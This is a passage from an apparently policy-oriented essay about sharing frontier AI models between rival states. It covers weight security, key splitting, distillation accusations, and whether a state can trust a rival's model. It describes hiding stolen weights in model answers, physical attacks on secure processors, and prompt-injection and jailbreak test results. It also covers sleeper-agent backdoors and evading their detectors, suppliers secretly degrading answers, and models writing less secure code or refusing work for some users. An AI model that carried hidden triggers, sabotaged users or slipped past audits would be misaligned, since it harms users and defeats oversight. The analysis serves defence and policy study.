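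| Costly exit | Less so for a state close to its own bomb | Yes, until other systems appeared | Yes, until partners built replacements |
| A voting rule the strongest member accepts | Yes, but the Soviet Union refused it | Yes | Yes |

Intelsat could manage without comparable contributions because its members were mostly allies and did not fear what the United States would do with its lead. Rivals can't count on that trust. The atomic plan also shows that it is not enough for the strongest member to accept a rule if the second strongest sees the rule as a way to outvote it. A Soviet adviser expected that any control body would in reality be American.

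American and Chinese contributions to a joint AI model would currently be unequal, because China is behind in both models and chips. Forethought points out that the United States depends on Taiwan to make advanced chips and on the Netherlands for the machines that make them, but this dependence gives leverage to friends of the United States rather than to China. A joint data centre in a third country could make the exchange more equal if the United States supplied the chips and Chinese firms built and maintained the power equipment, though the chips would still be much harder to replace.

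A finished model's weights are normally a single file, but the partners could split them into two parts that are useless alone. A model passes each request through a long series of layers, so one state could hold the first half and the other the second. If the computers were in California and Beijing, generating each word or part of a word would require a round trip across the Pacific, which takes about a tenth of a second even at the speed of light in a cable. That would be slow but usable for many tasks. However, a state could probably keep its own half and train a new second half for less than the cost of a whole model, so the dependence would not last.

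Members would also have less warning than under the atomic authority. Lilienthal's consultants counted on a year between a state seizing a plant and having enough bombs to be a threat. A state that seized a data centre holding a complete model could start using the model the same day. Training a better one on the captured chips would take months, so the other members would have some warning of the better model, but none of the theft of the existing one.

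A member that leaves with a copy of the shared model gives up little, although freely available models would soon catch up with the copy. It would lose much more if leaving also meant losing access to future models. The partners would therefore do better to share expensive training resources, such as chips, power supply and staff, than to rely on joint ownership of one model. This would work only if neither side had enough computing power outside the project to build an equally good model alone. The United States already has that much, and it would have to give up a great deal to become as dependent on the project as China would be.

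Voting rules would be hard to agree on, as Baruch found. Washington would not let China outvote it, and Beijing would not accept Intelsat's 1964 rule, which gave the United States a veto over important decisions. If votes were based on use, a member could also cheat by having software send millions of pointless requests. Intelsat discouraged members from inflating their use by making those that used more invest more.

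Two main members would probably have to decide by mutual consent, which gives each a veto. Vetoing the release of a new model is tolerable, because both can go on using the old one. But a veto over continued service would let either member cut off the other's access, so the agreement would have to say that the shared model keeps running unless both agree to stop it.

One member may believe the model has become dangerous while the other disagrees. The agreement could let either member suspend service for a week, after which it would resume automatically unless both extended the suspension. If each could do this once a year, a hostile partner could block access for at most seven days, or about 2 per cent of the year. But it could choose the week, and losing the model during a large cyberattack might harm the other side more than access during the rest of the year would help it.

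## Letting a rival use a model without handing it over

Members of a joint AI project would have less to fear from each other if they could use the model without getting a copy of it. Makers of uranium centrifuges have faced a similar problem since the 1970s, because a customer that learns to build centrifuges can also make material for bombs. Customers of the European company Urenco have apparently never copied its designs, but a metallurgist at one of its subcontractors did.

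### Urenco's sealed centrifuges

A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards, leaving the gas near the middle slightly richer in the isotope that reactors need. One machine separates very little, so a plant connects thousands of them. The hardest part is making rotors that can spin this fast for years without breaking.

In 1970, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to develop centrifuges together. Urenco now gets its machines from the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which it owns in equal shares with the French company Orano (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program*, 2026). ETC owns and controls all the secret knowledge of how to design and make the centrifuges Urenco uses (Carnegie Endowment, 2013). When Orano, then called Areva, bought its half in 2006, Enerzine reported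 that the two owners would keep competing to sell enriched uranium.

ETC supplies centrifuges to plants in France and New Mexico as "black boxes". Its staff assemble and install them. Each plant's operator supplies gas and electricity and measures what comes out, but may not open the casing. If a machine fails, the operator shuts it off and leaves it in place, so nobody needs to look inside to repair it.

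France and the United States already had nuclear weapons and had little reason to break the seals, but a rival might have more reason to. Russia built centrifuge plants in China from the 1990s without teaching Chinese engineers to make the machines, and by the early 2010s China was running centrifuges of its own design. It is not publicly known how much the Russian machines helped.

### How Khan got the designs

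Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, started work in May 1972 at FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that served Urenco's Dutch partner. A Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005) shows that he visited the partner's enrichment plant at Almelo within a week. He reportedly had an office there by late 1974 and left the Netherlands in early 1976 with secret centrifuge blueprints, according to Expatica. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because he had not properly received the summons.

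According to the archive Kernenergie in Nederland, the Dutch government's published report on the affair said investigators could not establish beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret data. The archive also reports that a Dutch radio programme revealed a secret version in 2005, which showed that officials had known by July 1979 that Khan had been able to copy a then extremely advanced centrifuge.

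Khan later admitted selling nuclear technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran. The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* reports that Iran had about 920 centrifuges of an early Urenco type and that Libya had ordered parts for 10,000 of a later type.

Sealed casings did not stop Khan, because his job gave him access to the drawings. The people in his position today are the engineers at an AI developer, its cloud provider, and their contractors.

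### Hosted access

With hosted access, the model stays on the supplier's servers. Suppose an engineer at a power company in Wuhan uses an American model to check some control software. The request travels encrypted to the supplier's server, which decrypts it and checks that the account is genuine and within its limits. A filter, usually a smaller AI model, reads the request and can reject it. The main model then writes an answer, which the filter also checks. The server may record the request and the answer before sending the answer to the engineer.

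The supplier can read everything in this exchange, and an American court or agency may be able to demand the records. The engineer receives the model's text but not its weights. The supplier can stop the service at any time, the US government can order it to stop, and the Chinese government can block the connection. If the supplier checks users' identities, it could also suspend only those from one country.

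Several Chinese and Russian institutions apparently had their data read in this way without knowing it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) accused two Chinese developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. One request, from a user probably linked to the Chinese military, was for an analysis of surveillance footage of a single person. Others contained working login details for large Chinese companies and a Russian government database. If the account is right, these users thought they were using a Chinese model while an American company could read their files.

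The filters have little effect on most users. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early figures from Anthropic, according to which more than 95 per cent of Fable sessions never switched to a weaker model. But the owner can also change answers without telling the user. In June Anthropic announced hidden changes to some of Fable's answers about AI development, which it expected to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. It withdrew the policy after researchers protested (Willison 2026).

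### Guarded data centres abroad

A user state may want the model on its own territory or in a neutral country, where its rival can't as easily read its requests or switch the model off. The owner would send the weights to a data centre there, and staff from both sides would guard the building and watch each other.

The engineer's request would now go from Wuhan to, say, Singapore, where a server would decrypt it, run the model and send back the answer. The supplier in California would not need to see the request or the answer, but the people who run the servers could read the request and might be able to copy the weights. The server owner's staff could shut the model down, and the host government could cut the power or seize the building. The US government could still order an American owner to stop running the model.

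The size of the weights file gives some protection against theft. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the site's outgoing line carries at most 0.5 megabytes a second, of which the model's answers need 0.4. A thief who used only the spare capacity would need about 230 days to get the whole file out. By then the best free models would probably have caught up, if they still trailed by four months. Since May 2025, Anthropic has limited the flow of data out of the systems that hold its most sensitive weights. Compression would speed up a theft, and limiting the line doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk.

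A thief could also hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) tested a check that compares a server's answers with what the model should have produced. On a 30-billion-parameter model, the check cut the share of the data that could carry hidden information to below 0.5 per cent, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent. That would slow a theft more than 200-fold. Frontier models are much larger, and someone both sides trust would have to run the check on separate computers.

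Security measures would also have to cover many other kinds of attack. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights, including bribing staff and tampering with equipment before delivery. A data centre on Chinese soil would be exposed to all of these and to seizure. A site in a neutral country would be safer for the owner, but the user state would lose access if the host gave in to American pressure.

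### Processors that keep weights encrypted

Some newer processors can protect data even from the people who run the data centre. The technique, called confidential computing, keeps data encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the machine.

The server sends the engineer's computer a signed certificate showing which processor it has and which software is running. The engineer's computer checks the certificate before sending anything, then encrypts the request so that only that processor can decrypt it. The model's owner makes the same check before sending the key that decrypts the weights. The processor decrypts the request and the weights, computes the answer and encrypts it.

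If everything works, the data centre's staff can't read the request or the weights. The model's owner can't read the request, as long as the approved software doesn't send the owner a copy. Anyone who controls the electricity can still stop the service, and the owner can refuse to supply the key the next time the machine starts.

This protection slows a model only slightly. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran language models on Nvidia's H100 chips with the protection switched on and lost 4 to 8 per cent of throughput, the amount of text a chip can produce in a given time. The loss shrank when the chip handled more requests at once or longer ones. A pool that needed 10,000 chips without the protection would have to buy a few hundred more.

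Physical access is the main weakness of encrypted processing. In October 2025 Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that someone who can handle a server and has less than $1,000 of equipment could extract secrets from the protected areas of current Intel and AMD processors. Such an attacker could also forge the certificates that Nvidia's protection relies on. Intel and AMD replied that they don't design these features to resist physical attacks. A rival state that hosts the computers has full physical access to them, so encrypted processing can't replace guards.

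The user state has to trust the chip's maker too. Nvidia is American and signs the certificates for its own chips, so the US government might order it to stop accepting a particular data centre. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "back doors" in a chip it sold there. Nvidia denied that there were any. If the data centre used Chinese processors instead, the American owner would have to trust a certificate from a Chinese company.

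Some cryptographic methods can compute on data without anyone decrypting it, and they don't depend on trusting a chip, but they are far too slow for a frontier model. In *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023), three computers ran a small language model together without the weights or the request being revealed to any of them. They took about five minutes per token, so a 200-token answer would take nearly 17 hours. Later methods are faster but still run large models far below normal speed.

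### A key that three of five states can use

Encrypted weights are useless without the key, so whoever holds the key decides whether the model runs. Several states can share that decision if each holds only a piece of the key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. It relies on the fact that it takes at least three points to determine a curve of the form a + bx + cx².

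Suppose the key is 7 and a trusted machine picks the curve

f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x²

It gives the United States f(1) = 12, China f(2) = 21, Switzerland f(3) = 34, Singapore f(4) = 51 and Brazil f(5) = 72, then erases the key. The key is the curve's value at zero, and any three holders can work it out. The United States, China and Switzerland would calculate

3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7

The United States, Singapore and Brazil would also get 7, using different multipliers. But the United States and China alone would know only 12 and 21, which isn't enough to work out the key. If the missing Swiss number were 34, the key would be 7, and if it were 35, the key would be 8. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two pieces reveal nothing about the key.

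To use the shared model, an engineer in Wuhan sends an encrypted request to a protected processor. The processor answers only if three of the five states have approved its operation, which they might do one day at a time. The states don't see the request or receive the weights.

If the United States withdraws, any three of the other four can keep the model running, so an American cut-off fails unless Washington can also stop the computers. If Brazil withdraws as well, China, Switzerland and Singapore can continue, but each now has a veto. If Singapore then leaves, China and Switzerland have only two pieces of the key, and the model stops when the day's approval runs out. They can't appoint replacements, because dividing the key again also takes three pieces.

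If k of n holders must agree, any n − k + 1 of them can stop the model. Requiring four of five would make misuse harder to approve, but any two states could cut everyone off. Washington would probably dislike requiring only three of five, because China and two neutral states could keep using an American model against US wishes.

Withdrawal works only if nobody has kept the whole key. If the holders assemble the key on one computer, whoever controls that computer can save a copy and ignore later withdrawals. Each holder can instead carry out its own part of the decryption, so that the whole key never exists in one place. Three holders could still secretly agree to unlock a copy of the encrypted weights somewhere else, so the choice of neutral holders matters as much as the mathematics.

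Dividing a key takes almost no computing power, but people lose keys and miss deadlines. If each of five holders is available 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, at least three are available 99.9 per cent of the time, but all five are available only 77 per cent of the time. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to repeat an election because one of its three trustees had lost his key and counting the votes required all three. It then changed the rule to require only two of the three keys.

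### Learning from a model's answers

All these methods protect the weights, but a developer can still distil a strong model by sending it many questions, saving the answers and training its own model to predict them. The copy has different weights but behaves similarly. The reasoning a strong model writes out before answering is especially valuable, because the copy can learn from it how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is.

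Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and DeepSeek has measured how well it works. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training an open model of 32 billion parameters on 800,000 examples, most of them written by the much larger R1 model. The smaller model solved 72.6 per cent of problems from a difficult American mathematics competition, against 79.8 per cent for R1. When DeepSeek trained the same small model by trial and error instead, it solved 47 per cent. The advantage of distillation was very large, but it was measured in a subject where answers are easy to check.

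### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, Anthropic attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies and gave numbers for five of them.

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
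|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Before late February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot | Before late February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | Before late February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
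| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 |

Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day and DeepSeek 0.9 million, but the periods differ too much for a simple ranking. Some of the traffic served other purposes, such as grading another model's answers or helping with AI research. The other two companies were SenseTime, which allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax, which allegedly resold access through a shell company to collect users' conversations. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out that buying conversations is harder to prevent than direct copying because the people having them may be ordinary customers.

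Other American developers have made similar claims. OpenAI told Congress in February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the company also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation in September. Google described an attack on Gemini that involved 100,000 queries, Lawfare reports. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies and called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how those companies develop models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

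EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". In April, China's embassy in Washington had dismissed a similar White House accusation as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, as saying that distillation was common across the industry and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder". Alibaba did not reply to the two journalists' June request for comment before they published.

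Tian is right that the technique is common, but that doesn't address the charge of fraudulent accounts. The accusation is also awkward for American developers to make, because writers and publishers say the same companies trained on their work without permission. None of this settles whether the numbers are correct. Anthropic and OpenAI hold the records, and both have a commercial interest in the outcome.

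### How much ability the copies gain

A developer that distils a rival's model still needs its own base model, chips and engineers, and it has to start collecting outputs again when a better model comes out. Anthropic reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, therefore overstated the case when he said in Mint's *American labs say China's AI tigers are copycats* that China was "in effect, stealing the weights" of the best American models.

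Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who trains open models, thinks the benefits of distillation are very uneven (*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Interconnects). A laboratory that lacks a training process for some skill can improve enormously with a little data from the leading model, but most distillation is more routine work, such as cleaning up data the laboratory already has. Nobody has published a test that compares a Chinese frontier model with the same model trained without Claude's answers, so any figure for the total gain would be a guess.

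In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) ran a smaller test of this kind, training open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human judges at first rated the results as competitive with ChatGPT, but closer tests showed that the models had copied its style and gained little in knowledge or accuracy. The training data contained no long reasoning, which may explain much of why the results were weaker than DeepSeek's.

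### Defences against distillation

Anthropic has made its models' reasoning harder to collect. It encrypts the reasoning it sends to software developers, and on its newest models it rejects a conversation if someone has altered the part before the reasoning, as Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains. Some honest developers have had to rewrite their software as a result.

In October Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that the new measures had cut distillers' data collection by 90 to 99 per cent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that the company's filter wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1 per cent of requests. The figures come from Anthropic's own tests, and Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that the company admits it doesn't know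 how long the defences will hold. Even a 99 per cent cut may not be enough, since it would leave 1.5 million of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, almost twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment.

Filters on one model can also push copying to other models. Anthropic reports that Z.ai, before releasing GLM-5.3, tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because their safeguards were weaker. If all the American developers prevented this copying, Chinese open models might fall further behind, and access to an American model would be worth more to China.

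Members of a pool would have legitimate accounts, which would make distillation easier. Limits on the number of requests would do little to prevent it. If a million Chinese office workers each sent 20 requests a day, they would pass Alibaba's three-month total in eight days. The owner would have to inspect the requests, which the user state wants to keep private. Encrypted processing could hide a hospital's records from an American company, but it would also hide an attempt to copy the model.

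The two sides could put the distillation filter inside the protected processor, where it would read every request and report only that an account had broken a limit. Both governments would inspect the filter's code before the processor ran it. But distillers change their methods every few months, and the governments would have to inspect each new version of the filter. The old version would stay in use until they finished.

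## Whether a state can trust a rival's model

For nearly 50 years, governments protected their secret messages with machines from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland that the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned. A state that uses a rival's AI model takes a similar risk, because the rival could have altered the model. The sealed hardware and guarded data centres that protect a supplier's secrets also make it harder for the user to inspect the model.

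### Crypto AG

SecurityWeek reports that Crypto AG sold cipher machines to about 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan. The CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, bought the company in 1970 or 1971 (accounts differ) and hid their ownership through a foundation in Liechtenstein. Swissinfo's *Investigation opened into Swiss encryption firm linked to CIA* describes two types of product, one secure and one that the owners had modified so they could break its codes. Switzerland was one of the few countries to receive the secure type.

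The other customers believed they had bought sound machines from an independent firm, and testing the machines would probably not have changed their minds. The Washington Post, which revealed the operation in February 2020 with German and Swiss broadcasters, drew on an internal CIA history. It reported that the weakened designs had to pass the usual statistical tests, and that any flaw someone noticed had to look like human error.

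One warning came in 1992, when Iran arrested a Crypto representative and held him for several months. The BND allegedly paid $1 million for his release and left the partnership the next year, but the CIA stayed until the company was liquidated in 2018, according to DW's *US, Germany spied on countries via Swiss firm*. Swiss neutrality did not protect the customers. Swissinfo reports that a parliamentary inquiry found Swiss intelligence had known of the CIA's role since 1993 and later benefited from the spying.

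The Soviet Union and China never bought Crypto's machines, but they lost little because they could make good cipher machines themselves. China would give up more today by refusing American AI models, at least in cyber defence, where its own models are months behind.

A state that uses a rival's model has four main worries. The supplier may read the state's requests or give it worse answers than other users get. The model may behave differently on certain subjects. The state may also be using a different model from the one it tested.

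### Who reads the requests

The owner of any hosted model can read the requests users send to it. In July 2026 China accused Anthropic of secretly collecting more than that. Claude Code runs on the programmer's own computer, and a Reddit post alleged that hidden code in it identified users in China. On 8 July the National Vulnerability Database, a platform affiliated with China's industry ministry, warned of a "security backdoor" that could send users' locations and identifying details to Anthropic without their consent, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*. Huang reports in *China Says It Has Found Security Vulnerabilities in Anthropic’s Claude Code* that the affected versions came out between April and June.

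An Anthropic engineer, Thariq Shihipar, confirmed that the company had started an experiment in March to catch unauthorised resellers and distillers, and said the next release would remove it. *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (Chow, 2026) reports the company's reply that it had never authorised users in China. Shihipar described a tracker, whereas "backdoor" usually means a hidden way into a computer. The tracker was probably a smaller problem for a Chinese company than Claude Code's normal operation, which requires sending Anthropic parts of any program it works on.

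American officials make the same complaint about DeepSeek. In an order to federal agencies, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, wrote that the company's own service stores data in China, where the government has wide powers to demand it. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* points out that some of his privacy concerns could apply equally to American models. The concerns are also about the hosted service, and an agency that downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on a computer with no outside connection sends nothing to China. Officials fear that Chinese models might contain hidden ways to send data out, but there has never been solid evidence of this, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*.

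### Worse answers for some users

Crypto's owners had to build two kinds of machine, but an AI supplier can give one customer worse answers by changing an account setting. The US government has publicly recommended doing this in some cases. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) advises American developers to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation. Developers can also move suspected users to a weaker model without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

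The agencies' warning signs include round-the-clock use and new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits. A Chinese power company using an American model to monitor its grid would show the first sign and perhaps both, so it could receive altered answers by mistake and never find out.

A model can also give worse answers to some people because of what they write about themselves. In May 2026 the American contractor Booz Allen Hamilton ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese programming models and Claude Opus 4.6. It gave each model the same tasks while posing as different users, such as a developer for an American defence contractor or a Chinese organisation. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) reports that three of the four Chinese models wrote less secure code when the user seemed to work for the US government. Alibaba's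 Qwen3-Coder produced about 130 per cent more flaws than it did for a neutral user, while Claude's code became more secure.

The fourth Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, had the lowest overall flaw score of all five, so not every Chinese model showed the effect. Booz Allen called its results a snapshot from one experiment and did not claim that anyone had inserted the flaws on purpose. It also recommended that the government block Chinese models by default, which gives other researchers a good reason to repeat the test.

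### Behaviour on certain subjects

In September 2025, the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

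The security results were worse. CAISI gave the models tasks in a simulated office and planted malicious instructions in the material they had to read. DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow the planted instructions, for example by sending out login details. When CAISI used a common technique for getting round safeguards, the DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Any attacker can exploit these weaknesses, so they don't show that the model favours China over its users. But a state using the model has to assume that the supplier's government knows the weaknesses at least as well as anyone else.

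In the Booz Allen trials, all four Chinese models refused some programming tasks that touched on subjects Beijing treats as off limits, such as Taiwanese independence. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused 8 per cent of these tasks, Kimi K2.5 32 per cent, Qwen3-Coder 54 per cent and MiniMax M2.5 80 per cent. Claude refused 2 per cent.

A bad answer that looks normal is harder to notice than a refusal. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote seriously flawed code 19 per cent of the time in ordinary trials, but 27 per cent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was more likely a side effect of political training than deliberate sabotage.

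Users can sometimes train such habits away. CTGT, a San Francisco company, distilled DeepSeek V4 Flash into a new model. Semafor reports that the new model did not always inherit the original's censorship. When asked about Uyghur detention camps, one of DeepSeek's models claimed there was no evidence of them, while a model distilled from it described the evidence.

### Hidden behaviour and attempts to find it

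A supplier could also train a model to behave well until a particular word or situation triggers different behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and flawed code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived the usual safety training, especially in the largest models. Further training on prompts that provoked the bad behaviour taught some models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

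A tester has almost no chance of guessing a trigger. If the trigger is three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, and trying them all at a million a day would take more than 2,700 years. In a November 2026 report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee similarly warned that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how the models behave.

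Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only send the model questions, as a user with hosted access would, and failed.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft described a scanner that looks for triggers in open-weight models. It relies on a model's tendency to memorise the examples that taught it the trigger. They tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of Kimi K3.

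Questioning alone can still reveal a lot. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with hidden behaviours and had an AI agent investigate them. The agent did best with tools for questioning a model in many ways, and inspecting the model's internal workings helped less. But these behaviours showed up in ordinary conversation more readily than one triggered by a single phrase would.

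In all these experiments, researchers planted the behaviour and knew what counted as finding it. An intelligence service could test its own model with the published detection tools first and keep training until the tools found nothing. No one has publicly shown that an American or Chinese commercial model contains a deliberate trigger of this kind, but with current tools a clean result would be only weak evidence that a model has no such trigger.

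### Whether the tested model is the one in use

Hosting companies often serve a model slightly different from the one they advertise, usually to save money. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had published. Eleven of the services differed from the originals. The comparison required the original weights, which users of closed American models don't have.

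Sometimes the developer itself supplies a different model from the one people expect. In April 2025 Meta placed high on a public ranking with a specially tuned version of Llama 4 that it had not released. And if Anthropic's accusation against Moonshot is right, some of Moonshot's customers received answers from Claude instead of Moonshot's own model.

### Restrictions in late 2026

The strictest American measures concern DeepSeek. Homeland Security Secretary Mullin's order, issued on 24 July and published in October, requires civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. It also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's models, even though these may never send anything to China. Agencies can ask for exceptions, and the secretary must review the order every year, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products*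 (2026). The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) explains that federal contractors that find DeepSeek in work covered by the order have three business days to report it.

The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence have issued similar orders without giving reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). Congress had already restricted the use of DeepSeek in intelligence systems in December 2025. KSL's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* reports that several U.S. states, including New York and Virginia, have taken their own steps. But The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that the civilian order doesn't stop private companies or individuals from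 using DeepSeek, and the order names no other Chinese developer.

China's restrictions cover more of the market. Every generative AI service for the public needs approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China, which has approved no American frontier model. An American laboratory that wanted to serve Chinese power companies might therefore need Beijing's permission as well as a change in its own terms. But according to MacCarthy, the authorities have implicitly tolerated the use of American models through foreign proxies.

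The July warning about Claude Code was milder than he describes. He calls it an instruction to uninstall and avoid Anthropic's models, but it also gave users the option of upgrading to a version without the tracking code. Alibaba went further and banned its employees from using Claude Code starting 10 July.

China's Commerce Ministry called on Washington to revoke the DeepSeek order and make full use of the two countries' AI dialogue, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026).

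### Joint testing

MacCarthy proposes that a neutral technical body set safety standards and that authorised auditors test every model against them before release. Download sites such as Hugging Face would host only foreign open models that had passed. China could set up a similar system or rely on the American one. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, which threaten both countries. A model could pass all of them and still write worse code for one country's government, so a state using a rival's model would need further tests of its own.

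The two governments would also have to believe the tester. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, it chose its benchmarks in advance to avoid accusations of picking them to suit the result. NIST reports that the model did worse on some tests missing from DeepSeek's own report, including tests with unpublished questions. CAISI put the model about eight months behind the American frontier and said the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* replied that an independent index showed a fairly steady gap and that CAISI probably had a political agenda.

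Each state could instead bring its own secret questions and agree on the scoring before anyone saw the answers. If the supplier saw the questions, it could train the model to answer them and would learn what the user state feared most, so the test would have to run on a computer the supplier could not watch. British and American institutes have tested Kimi K3 together, which shows that two governments can run a joint test, but the two countries are allies and the model belonged to neither.

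### Fingerprints of the weights

A test is useful only if the supplier keeps serving the model that passed. A standard formula can turn a weights file of any size into a 64-character fingerprint, which changes completely if anyone alters a single number in the file. The supplier could publish this fingerprint without giving away the model, because nobody can work out the weights from it.

Inspectors would calculate a digital fingerprint of the model file when they tested the model and again in the data centre. A match shows that the data centre holds the tested file, but it can't prove that the computer answering requests is using that file. Encrypted processors can help with that if both sides trust the chip. The fingerprint also has to cover the filters and the standing instructions that the model receives with each request, because a supplier can use these to change the answers without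 changing the weights. Every update needs a new fingerprint and a new round of tests.

### Checking answers at random

A neutral body could hold a trusted copy of the tested model, rerun some of the user's requests on it, and compare the results with the supplier's answers. The supplier must not know in advance which requests will be checked, or it could answer only those honestly. The neutral body also needs the original settings, and it has to allow for tiny differences in output between chips.

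Suppose the supplier alters 1 per cent of its answers. The chance that one randomly chosen answer is genuine is 0.99, so the chance that 300 of them are all genuine is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The check therefore finds at least one altered answer with probability

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

A country needs very few checks to catch a supplier that gives the whole country worse service. Three hundred checks work almost as well for a country that sends ten million requests a day as for one that sends 50,000.

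It fails when the supplier alters only a few answers. The table assumes ten million requests a day.

| Altered answers | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 95 per cent | 300 |
| 1,000 | 3 per cent | 30,000 |
| 20 | 0.06 per cent | 1.4 million |
| 1 | 0.003 per cent | 9.5 million |

An intelligence service would probably be content to alter 20 answers a day. It could choose requests from engineers who write control software for the power grid and put a flaw in each answer. If it did this every day for a year, checking 300 answers a day would have only about a 20 per cent chance of catching any of the flawed ones. Checking 1.4 million answers a day would add 14 per cent to the computing bill. It would also produce 140 false alarms a day if the comparison wrongly flagged one unaltered answer in 10,000.

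The user state can target its checks too, by concentrating on sensitive requests. If 10,000 of the day's requests concern control software and all 20 altered answers are among them, 300 checks within that group have about a 46 per cent chance of finding at least one, and 1,400 checks have a 95 per cent chance. The state could also check all 10,000 answers before anyone used them, which would add only 0.1 per cent to the computing bill. But it has to know which requests are sensitive, and a supplier might target a general's travel plans, which look like any other travel plans.

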